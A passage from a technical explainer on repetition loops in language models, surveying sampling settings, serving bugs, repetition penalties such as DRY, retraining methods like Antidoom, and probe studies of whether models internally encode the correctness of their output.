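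In *When the model overthinks*, Lai describes the same model getting stuck in software that answers homeowners' questions. Lai's company noticed the problem when its cost per task rose by 37%. Its engineers raised the output limit from 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, but this only made each failure four times as expensive. They then replayed 25 failed requests, and every one looped again.

Adding random characters to the request helped only sometimes. A message telling the model that it had used up its reasoning budget worked better, rescuing 76% of the requests on the first retry and 84% of the remainder on the second. Lai reports a total of 92%, although those two rates imply 96%. Both methods change the context, so the better result suggests that the message's content mattered.

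Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This warning fits Asai's case, but not every complaint. In *Big Problem! Gemini 3.0 pro preview thought token exceeding problem*, komin reported excessive reasoning at both 0 and 1.0. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a programmer complained that at 1.0 the model made unrequested changes to code and introduced bugs.

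### Gemma 4 on home computers

Users who run a model themselves can change more than the temperature. A user in the forum thread *Gemma4* reported running the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 4 bits on a laptop, where it looped with four different coding agents. The temperature was already 1.0, and lowering it to 0.85 didn't help. The loops stopped when the user applied a repetition penalty of 1.08 to tokens that had appeared in the last 4,096. The software, llama.cpp, divides a repeated token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive, so a logit of 20 falls to about 18.5, below that of an unused token at 19.

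The same user later switched to an 8-bit copy and saw no loops either. This doesn't show whether the extra precision helped, because the penalty stayed on. Also, only the 4-bit copy came from a version of the model that Google had trained to tolerate rounding.

In other replies, one user stopped similar loops by choosing a *smaller* copy of the model, so that it and its context fitted into video memory. Another, using the 26-billion-parameter model, found no sampling setting that helped. These may be different faults with the same symptom.

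Such loops can occur without low-precision weights. In *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user described long loops in Qwen3.8-27B with 16-bit weights. The model worked well with reasoning switched off. However, the software stored its cache at 8 bits, so the set-up wasn't at full precision throughout.

### What the model cards advise

In the model card for DeepSeek-R1, the documentation published with the weights, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". The card doesn't mention greedy decoding by name, but the range excludes it, since greedy decoding is equivalent to a temperature of 0.

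In its Qwen3 documentation, Alibaba's Qwen team tells users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in reasoning mode, because this "can lead to performance degradation and endless repetitions". For a quantised Qwen3-8B, the team also recommends a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of every token already in the output.

*Qwen3.5 0.8B*, noizu's republication of the Qwen3.5-0.8B model card, describes the model as "more prone to entering thinking loops" than other Qwen3.5 models, even with the recommended settings. The card advises developers to watch the output as it arrives and interrupt any loop. It also suggests adjusting the presence penalty between 0 and 2, but warns that high values can cause the model to mix languages and slightly reduce its performance. Its sampling advice gives no warning about greedy decoding.

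| Model | Temperature for reasoning | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5–0.7, preferably 0.6 | no system prompt |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, quantised | 0.6 | the same, plus presence penalty 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, text tasks | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20, presence penalty 1.5 |

Recommended temperatures have risen since DeepSeek-R1. According to Together AI, a company that hosts models, DeepSeek now recommends 1.0 for its V4 Pro, and lower values can make the reasoning collapse. A higher temperature only partly helps, because it can break a loop but doesn't give the model the skill it lacks. The model cards show that developers take looping seriously, but they give no loop rates, so they don't show how common it is.

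### Wrong tokens from a sound model

A full-size model with undamaged weights can produce garbage if the software that runs it malfunctions. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering some users with nonsense. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) quotes an answer containing the phrase "grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". Later in that answer, the model repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping.

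OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to a software update. The programs that run the model's calculations on graphics processors gave incorrect results on some hardware. Software handles tokens as numbers, and the system picked slightly wrong ones. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small error can put a nonsensical word into the context. OpenAI reported normal operation less than eight hours after it began investigating, too soon to have retrained a model of that size.

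Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the service that runs its Claude models. One sent requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected how the system chose tokens.

On 25 August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. Even greedy decoding could pick such a token, because the probabilities were wrong. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

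The other fault could remove the highest-scoring token before the decoder chose one. The software first selects a set of high-scoring tokens. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, which should make mistakes only among the lowest-ranked candidates. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the top token.

In the refund example, losing "look up" would leave "escalate", "clarify" and "deny", whose probabilities would become 0.56, 0.39 and 0.05 after rescaling. Greedy decoding would then choose "escalate", even though "look up" was the correct action and the model had given it the highest probability.

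A rounding mismatch could also make the top token disappear. The model calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Suppose two tokens have scores of 20.05 and 20.00. The 16-bit format stores only multiples of 0.125 in this range, so both scores round to 20.00, but at 32 bits the first is still higher. Two parts of the program can then rank different tokens first. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for dropped tokens at temperature 0, which also happened to hide the compiler bug. The company removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, and this exposed the bug.

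The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on unrelated operations or whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which also means that a wrong token doesn't always lead to a loop.

### Templates, output formats and lost settings

Mistakes in the set-up can look like faults in the model. Wang and colleagues found that FastChat, which received their requests, wasn't passing the sampling settings correctly to vLLM, which ran the model. A user in that position might conclude that changing the temperature has no effect, when in fact the decoder never received the new value. Some services deliberately ignore sampling settings. Schmalbach, in a blog post about Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept temperature, top-p and top-k settings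 but don't apply them.

Chat templates cause similar confusion. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user described tool calls ending up in the model's reasoning text under several versions of vLLM. *Qwen3.5-13B-Strict-Instruct* credits a repaired template with fixing repeats and loops, but its developer also merged two models and added layers, which may explain some of the improvement.

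Strict output formats can also cause a model to repeat itself endlessly. Some services block every token that would break a required format, such as JSON. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a user reported output that repeated "end." until it reached the limit, and solved the problem by no longer enforcing the format for complex reasoning. In *Gemini-2.5-flash generates infinite token sequences*, another user saw endless line breaks or tabs when the model wrote non-English text in a fixed format. JSON allows any number of these between entries, so the format check wouldn't stop them. A newer version of the model reportedly fixed this problem.

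### Telling the causes apart

Someone who sees a loop should save the exact prompt and settings, then rerun them unchanged several times. A prompt that fails every time, like Lai's 25, makes later tests quick. Rare loops take much longer to study. If 4% of requests loop, there is a 44% chance (0.96^20) of seeing no loops in 20 runs, even if nothing has improved. It takes 74 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

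The next step is to change one thing and keep everything else the same.

| Change | If the loops stop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding to the developer's recommended sampling settings | The decoding rule helped to trap the model |
| A low-bit copy to an 8-bit or 16-bit copy of the same model | Rounding contributed |
| The current chat template to the developer's own | The old template contributed, perhaps by hiding the end of a turn |
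| The current serving software to another program, with the same weights | The old software or its default settings contributed |

After each change, the tester needs to check that it took effect. Two long answers to the same prompt at temperature 1 should differ. If they match word for word, the decoder may still be greedy, or the software may be reusing a random seed or a stored answer. To compare two programs, the tester can give both the same tokens and check that their next-token probabilities nearly agree. A single test can still miss a fault like Anthropic's, which came and went with server conditions.

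One version of DeepSeek-R1 quantised to about 1.58 bits looped endlessly while another of similar size worked, so the number of bits doesn't fully determine how a quantised copy behaves. Customers of a hosted service usually can't change the precision or the software, so they can only test changes to the prompt and to the settings the provider applies.

If the loops continue after all four changes, the cause is more likely to be the model's training or a gap in its knowledge. An easier version of the same task can test this, because most models loop less on problems they can solve.

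Causes can also combine. A 4-bit copy might loop under greedy decoding but not under sampling, while the 16-bit original loops under neither. Either raising the precision or switching to sampling would then stop the loops, so someone who tried only one of these could blame that factor alone and miss the other. Testing both copies with both decoding methods takes four runs and would show that the loops occur only when low precision and greedy decoding are combined.

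## Trials of remedies, and what they show about causes

A remedy can test an explanation if it changes only one part of the process. Changing the decoding rule leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it shows what keeps a loop going. Retraining shows whether the model has to enter the loop at all, provided the decoder stays the same. But a remedy that penalises repetition directly will probably reduce it whatever the cause, so a lower loop rate isn't enough to confirm an explanation.

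### Penalties on tokens already used

The most common remedies lower the logits of tokens already in the context. The table gives the three standard formulas, where z is the token's original logit.

| Penalty | New logit of a token already in the context |
|---|---|
| Repetition penalty, strength θ | z / θ if z is positive, z × θ if z is negative |
| Presence penalty, strength α | z − α |
| Frequency penalty, strength α | z − α × (number of times used) |

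Suppose a token has a logit of 20 and has appeared ten times. A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the logit to 18.2, and a presence penalty of 1 lowers it to 19. A frequency penalty of 0.1 also lowers it to 19, but would lower it to 15 after fifty uses. The other two penalties stay the same however often the token appears.

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) identifies a flaw in the first formula. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the repetition penalty's effect depends on where the logits lie relative to zero. If a used token has a logit of 3 and an unused one has 2, a penalty of 1.3 lowers the used token's logit to 2.3, which is still higher. Adding 5 to both logits first means the penalty lowers the used token's logit from 8 to 6.2, below the unused token's 7.

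Hollows ran five models with greedy decoding, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs gave identical text. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, 58% to 96% of the tokens differed. Much of that difference follows from a single early split, because two texts rarely match again once they diverge. With a presence penalty, the two runs never diverged. The same repetition penalty can therefore be mild on one model and severe on another, so a setting that stops loops on one model may not suit another.

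### Damage to text that has to repeat

Structured text has to reuse brackets, commas and quotation marks. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 JSON objects in set formats. Without a penalty, 97% were valid. With a penalty of 1.1, 95.5% were valid, but with a penalty of 1.3, only 23% were.

When the correct token has a positive logit and its strongest rival hasn't appeared yet, greedy decoding switches to the rival if

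lead of the correct token < z × (1 − 1/θ)

When a token's logit is 20, a penalty of 1.1 cancels any lead below 1.8, or odds of about 6 to 1. A penalty of 1.3 cancels leads of up to 4.6, or odds of about 100 to 1. The model can therefore assign nearly all the probability to a closing bracket before the penalty is applied and still write something else.

Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of logits removes the dependence on zero. It also restored 97% validity at a strength of 1.3, but mainly because it barely affects tokens with a probability near 1. A probability of 0.999, for example, becomes 0.999^1.3, or 0.9987. A loop token can be just as probable as a required bracket, and both have appeared before, so a penalty based only on probability and previous appearance can't distinguish them.

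Lazaridis and colleagues found similar damage in code when they asked Gemma 4 E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, all 30 answers were sound as far as they went. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 ran to the 4,096-token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented names or broken syntax. In one, the model used the real command "writeln!" several times, then began writing "writable!", which doesn't exist in Rust. The same penalty turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

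The penalty probably pushed the correct token below one that hadn't yet appeared in the text, although the researchers didn't measure the logits to confirm this. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 wrote all its programs cleanly at every setting, perhaps because its correct tokens had larger leads over the alternatives. A strong penalty can therefore replace repetition with garbage even in a model whose weights are undamaged.

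Penalties also had mixed effects on doom loops. With a penalty of 1.15, the unedited 26-billion-parameter Gemma finished 29 of 48 answers to the three difficult list prompts, up from 14. In the 31-billion-parameter model, the same penalty cut the number of answers stuck in tight or soft loops from 26 to 13. But the model more often kept correcting itself until it reached the limit (17 answers, up from 6), so it finished only two more answers. This fits the suspicion that the larger model lacked a fact it needed.

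### DRY penalises the continuation of a match

A more selective rule lowers a token's score only if choosing it would continue a copy of earlier text. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested such a rule, called DRY after the paper's title. Weidmann had proposed it in 2024, and popular programs for running models locally, including llama.cpp, already offer it. At each step, DRY works as follows:

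1. It takes the end of the context and looks for earlier places where the same tokens occur.
2. It notes which token came next in each of those places, and the number n of tokens that match.
3. If n is at least 2, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2) from that next token's logit. When a token followed several matches, the longest one counts.
4. A match can't extend across a sequence breaker, which by default is a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. DRY never penalises the breakers themselves.

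Suppose the context is "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on", with one token per word. The last four words match the first four, and the word after the first four was "the". DRY therefore lowers the logit of "the" by 0.8 × 1.75², or 2.45. After a match of ten tokens, the penalty would be about 70, enough to rule out almost any token.

Weidmann and colleagues' main test covered 16,566 outputs from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts included dialogue, stories, formatted text and exact copying. The table shows how often the chosen token extended a match of at least four tokens.

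| Decoding rule | Tokens that continued an earlier passage |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Random penalties, applied as often as DRY's | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeating any four-token sequence | 4.3% |

DRY cut these repeated continuations by 47%, while the random penalties had almost no effect. The penalty therefore has to target the token that continues the copy, rather than just disturb the model's choices. This fits the evidence that copying by attention heads helps keep loops going.

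The 47% drop is weaker evidence about loops. DRY penalises exactly the event that the researchers counted, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. The main test also ran at temperature 1 with a limit of 256 tokens, which gives a long loop little chance to develop. Human judgments are more independent evidence. When reviewers compared pairs of answers on how well they avoided loops, they preferred DRY in 48% of cases and no penalty in 7%, with the rest tied.

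The breakers protect repetition that a text's layout requires. When Weidmann and colleagues removed them, repeated continuations in tables and dialogue fell a little further, but the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token required by the format rose from 1.2% to 28.4%.

### Why a fixed penalty can leave a loop locked

Two months later, Chen and Wang asked which penalties can free a model that is already stuck in a loop. They concluded that it depends on whether the penalty keeps growing as the loop continues.

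Under top-p sampling at 0.9, a position locks once the loop token's probability reaches 0.9. A penalty of size d lowers that token's log-odds by at most d, so the position still locks if

log-odds of the loop token − d ≥ log-odds of 0.9

The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.2. With a penalty of 1, the position locks at a probability of 0.961, and with a penalty of 3, it locks at 0.9945. Repetition can push the probability above both values, so a fixed penalty may delay the lock without preventing it.

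Chen and Wang checked this on their eleven models, using the same repeated passages as in their survival measurements. A presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the passages locked in ten models, and 19% in the other, Gemma-2-2B. A frequency penalty that counted only the last 64 tokens left 56% to 99% locked in the same ten models, because the count can't keep rising. When the penalty counted the whole context, no passage was still locked at the end.

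That kind of frequency penalty has a drawback in ordinary use. On structured prompts, a strength of 0.1 cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B loops that reached the length limit from 54 to 7. But the model produced only 43% of the requested list items, compared with 66% without the penalty. Common words and required symbols also build up high counts, so the penalty on them grows even without a loop.

### DRY's blind spot

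DRY's penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, but sequence breakers limit that length. If the longest stretch without a breaker in a loop has g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1, and the largest possible penalty is

0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3), or zero if g is 2 or less

A loop that repeats the line "status: ok" could have only one token between breakers, so DRY would never penalise it, however many times the line recurred. Loops are especially common in JSON records, dialogue and short list items, which are full of breakers such as colons, quotation marks and line breaks.

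To isolate the effect of the breakers, Chen and Wang took 40 sentences per model and inserted a colon after every few tokens. The table includes only passages that got stuck repeating under top-p sampling alone.

| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Passages still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 123 | 0% |

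When the test was repeated with semicolons, which aren't breakers, DRY freed all 2,843 passages that had locked. The text was otherwise the same, so the breakers explain why the decoder had failed to leave those loops.

The same limit appeared when models wrote freely. In 1,780 outputs, DRY reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109, and all the remaining loops had at most seven tokens between breakers. The number of loops with five or fewer tokens between breakers rose from 70 to 83, so DRY can move a model out of one loop and into another that it can't break.

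### Counting the copies instead

Removing the breakers would close the blind spot, but it damages structured text. Chen and Wang instead added a term that counts copies. For each candidate token, it counts how often that token has already followed the latest 24 tokens, ignoring breakers. Once the count reaches 2, the penalty is

0.8 × 3^(count − 2)

Counts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give penalties of 0.8, 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. The penalty rises with each copy, even in a loop of very short lines. When both rules are active, the decoder applies the larger penalty.

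The table combines 1,800 structured outputs from five models, with each model's usual sampling settings as the starting point.

| Setting | Outputs with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Loops still started when both rules were active, but in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B they typically ended after five or six repetitions. Interrupting the copying stopped every loop, so a long loop requires continued copying.

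Stopping the loops didn't complete most of the answers. Qwen3-4B produced 34% of the requested list items without a penalty and 38% with both rules, while Llama-3.1-8B produced 66% and 73%. Qwen fell short partly because some answers were still in the reasoning stage at the 3,000-token limit. With both rules, slightly more outputs than with DRY alone had no exact loop but consisted mostly of nearly identical lines, so a few exact loops also seem to have turned into near-copies.

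### What reasoning loses when copying is harder

The larger cost of DRY appeared on mathematics. Chen and Wang compared accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Model and test | Accuracy without a penalty | Change with DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 points | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
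| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

DRY starts penalising a match after only two tokens, but a derivation has to copy expressions from one line to the next. In one answer, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as the final result. The count term acts only on longer passages that have already recurred, so it left accuracy almost unchanged.

Weidmann and colleagues had found no such loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger, the problems were easy for it, and they set DRY's look-back range to 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. The shorter range explains only part of the disagreement. When Chen and Wang used that range, Qwen3-4B still lost 9.2 points on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B's result barely changed.

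Both rules also interfere when a user asks for repetition. When prompts asked for several exact copies of a text, DRY cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%, with or without the count term. In a stricter test, using the count term alone recovered about half of what DRY lost. Models therefore need the same ability that sustains a loop to carry an equation forward or quote a sentence accurately.

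### Early training methods

Retraining can lower the probability of a repeat before the decoder makes its choice. Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019. They argued that the standard objective pays too little attention to which token ranks first, although greedy decoding depends entirely on that ranking. Their method adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct token) − α × the sum of ln(1 − probability of c)

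The sum covers every earlier token c in the context except the correct one. If the model gives a wrong repeat a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 0.9 it adds 2.3. A later stage of training penalises tokens in repeated sequences in text the model itself generates.

The new objective made text less repetitive under greedy decoding and beam search, so neither method inevitably produces as much repetition as it did with the original model. But this is weak support for the view that the standard objective is a primary cause, because a loss that penalises repeated words should reduce repetition whatever its cause.

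Xu and colleagues introduced DITTO in 2022 alongside their measurements of self-reinforcement. It is a training method that targets the rising probabilities more directly. They built training examples by repeating a sentence many times, then trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. This reduced repetition, which supports the idea that self-reinforcement sustains loops, though it doesn't show where self-reinforcement comes from.

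### Training on the model's own loops

More recent methods use loops the model produced itself. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 post about a small reasoning model, reports the loop rate after each training stage.

| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on example reasoning traces | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
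| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

For preference training, the fine-tuned model wrote six answers to each prompt, five by sampling and one with greedy decoding. Another language model scored them. Training then made the best-scoring answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. If any of the six looped, a looping answer was rejected, even if another scored lower. Early in reinforcement learning, the developers also penalised repeated token sequences.

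Fine-tuning on example traces hardly changed the loop rate, but training that rejected the model's own loops cut it by more than two thirds. This matches the results of retraining 2-bit models on their own output.

The reinforcement learning result is harder to interpret. The model practised mathematics, tool use and following instructions in that stage, so it may have looped less partly because it became better at the tasks. The developers also merged many versions of the model during training. Still, it had 1.2 billion parameters throughout, so a model of this size can have a high or a very low loop rate.

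### Retraining the token that starts a loop

In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, a much narrower method. It changes the model's preference at the one token where a repeat begins, instead of comparing whole answers.

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A detector finds the loops and marks the first token of the first repeat, where the model starts to write the same passage again. This is the rejected token.
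3. The software collects up to 20 other tokens that the original model considered likely at that position, after removing very short ones and symbols.
4. It balances the examples so that a few common tokens don't dominate, because suppressing words like "Wait" too strongly harms reasoning.
5. Training raises the alternatives above the rejected token and holds the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

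In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. Liquid AI suggests that the model defaults to such overused tokens when it is uncertain. The counts only partly support this, because "the" is very common in any English text and most of the loops began with tokens other than these four.

The loop rate on difficult mathematics and programming prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Benchmark scores rose for both models, although they learned no new mathematics or programming from the training examples. Loops must therefore have caused some of their wrong answers on problems they could otherwise solve.

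The method gives the clearest evidence that long loops depend on how they start. It adds no penalty during decoding, and greedy decoding would still be unable to leave a locked loop, but the retrained models enter far fewer loops. The training may also have weakened copying in general, since every rejected token was the start of a copy. Measuring the retrained models' self-reinforcement curves would help separate these two effects.

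### Outside tests of the method

Lazaridis and colleagues used this method to retrain Qwen3.5-4B. The retraining removed every detected loop from the answers to 400 new prompts at a temperature of 0.01, which is almost greedy. But the number of answers that ended by themselves rose only from 95 to 189, so more than half still reached the 4,000-token limit. Some of these may have been making progress, while others may have kept revising without repeating themselves exactly.

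Training for too long undid much of the benefit. The successful version stopped early, once the alternatives outranked the rejected token in about 40% of the examples. A version trained on all the examples still looped on 26 prompts, and its GSM8K score fell from 88.2% to 15.4%. Liquid AI also warns that overtraining can create new loops. The company sometimes repeats the whole procedure, because removing one set of loops can reveal others that start elsewhere.

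The method didn't help Gemma 4 E4B. The model looped in 18 of 96 answers both before and after training, because four answers stopped looping and four others started. The procedure produced only about 2,000 training examples for this model, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. The test prompts also asked for factual lists that the model may not know enough to complete, while the training prompts came from Liquid AI's general mixture. The failure could therefore reflect too few examples, the wrong kind of examples or missing knowledge.

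### Greedy decoding after the loops are gone

Liquid AI also measured how temperature affected benchmark scores before and after the training. The original LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose, because it looped less. After the training, it scored best with near-greedy decoding and worse at a temperature of 1. Qwen3.5-4B behaved the same way.

The most important result from the trials of remedies is that near-greedy decoding was no longer the worst setting once the loops disappeared. Most of the harm therefore came from combining a model that starts loops with a decoder that can't leave them, rather than from always choosing the likeliest token. With the loops gone, a higher temperature mainly adds mistakes, because the decoder more often picks tokens to which the model assigns a lower probability.

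The common advice to raise the temperature is still reasonable for models that loop. But when a higher temperature improves such a model's scores, it may do so by preventing loops rather than by helping the model explore better ideas. Liquid AI thinks people have often confused the two effects.

In Chen and Wang's tests with structured prompts, raising the temperature helped one model and harmed another. They switched off top-p for these runs, and each row covers 360 outputs.

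| Model | Temperature | Loops that ran to the limit | Requested list items produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 53 | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 24 | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 40 | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0 | 46.7% |

At the higher temperature, Qwen3-4B looped less and produced more of the items the prompts asked for. Llama-3.1-8B no longer got stuck in loops that ran to the length limit, but it produced far fewer of the items, so the higher temperature hurt its results more than the loops had.

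Near-greedy decoding can be best only where the model's top choice is usually right, which it wasn't in the star-graph experiments when the network couldn't learn which path to take. Liquid AI's evidence comes from benchmark scores for two small models, so it doesn't show that greedy decoding suits stories or other open-ended writing.

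## Does the model check whether its output is correct?

Whether a model checks its output depends on three questions with different answers: whether the decoding rule checks anything, whether the network holds information about being wrong or stuck, and whether that information changes what the model writes. Repeating one sentence for thousands of tokens therefore doesn't prove that nothing inside the model checks whether its output is correct.

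### What the decoding rule compares

The decoding rule uses only token probabilities, so it can't check whether the output is correct. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with a probability of 0.55 for "Sydney" and 0.40 for "Canberra" (invented figures). Greedy decoding picks "Sydney", which is wrong, because it has the higher probability. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would pick "Canberra" for the same reason.

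Nothing in the cycle measures progress either. The length limit counts tokens whether they solve the problem or repeat a phrase. Repetition penalties and DRY only compare new tokens with old ones. The end token's probability is the closest thing to a signal of completion, but it estimates how likely a text like this one is to stop here, not whether the answer is finished. Phi-4-reasoning could therefore present its answer and then repeat closing remarks until it reached the limit.

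A model's probabilities carry some information about correctness, because models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers. They are less reliable when the model loops, because looping text has very low perplexity, meaning the model assigns it high probability.

The network might still check its output, since its input includes everything it has written so far. If some layer detected an error, it could raise the logit of "Wait" or of the end token, and the decoder would act on that check without doing any checking itself. Models that almost never loop use the same decoding rules, so the fact that these rules ignore truth doesn't show whether a particular network contains such a check.

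### Reading correctness from the network

Researchers use probes to look for such information. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from the network's activations, without changing the network. Most studies report AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

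Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten data sets under greedy decoding. They marked each answer right or wrong, then trained probes at different points in the output to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

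| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the last token of the output | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer did better than the logits in every column, and on mathematics it did much better than asking the model. Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers per question raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question where Mistral showed no preference for the correct answer. The activations therefore held information that ordinary decoding did not use.

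But a probe trained on one skill, such as recalling facts, rarely beat the logits on a different skill, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than one general signal.

Some later probes did worse than guessing on new material. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and then tested them on the same statements with "not" added. In early layers, the probes classified true statements as false and false ones as true. They may have learned to detect whether two names belong together, which no longer indicates that a statement is true once it contains "not". Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

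*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had near-perfect scores when tested on the kind of falsehood they were trained on, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, so there may be a shared signal that training on one kind misses.

### Correctness, or something that goes with it

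A probe can succeed by detecting a clue that merely accompanies correct answers, such as a short answer or an easy question. Bhandari, M R and colleagues tried to remove such clues from tests on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers, and the probe had to predict whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers received each word equally often, so neither the answer alone nor the word alone predicted whether the word was right.

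The probes were trained on one trivia collection and reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on new questions from it. Without retraining, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second collection and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covers obscure subjects. Ordinary correctness probes did worse in five of these six transfer tests. The signal in small models therefore carries over to new questions, but only weakly.

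The design doesn't remove every shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that predicts a match for "short and True" or "long and False" would be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. The researchers' best probes could learn such combinations more easily than their simple linear ones.

Question difficulty may also help predict whether an answer is correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, a design unrelated to repetitive output. Using activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, confidence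 combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did.

Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so difficulty doesn't fully explain its results. But a language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens from the text alone did about as well, so much of the information was already in the text. On school mathematics, the comparison between answers to the same question was inconclusive.

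*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the strongest case for doubting that models check whether their output is correct. Its probes predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, and 2.5 points worse on obscure items. The paper argues that a network must encode a decision it makes itself, such as refusing to answer, but need not encode correctness, which is "a relation between output and world". Activations also helped little in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). They added 0.03 and 0.06 to the AUROC on multiple-choice questions, and less than 0.005 on a task where the output alone already predicted correctness almost perfectly.

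These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare the activations with different baselines. Orgad and colleagues predicted correctness better from the activations than from the logits, while the sceptical studies also controlled for the question or for everything the output reveals. A network can contain real information about correctness even if an outside observer could work out most of it from the question and the text.

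### Reasoning models and intermediate answers

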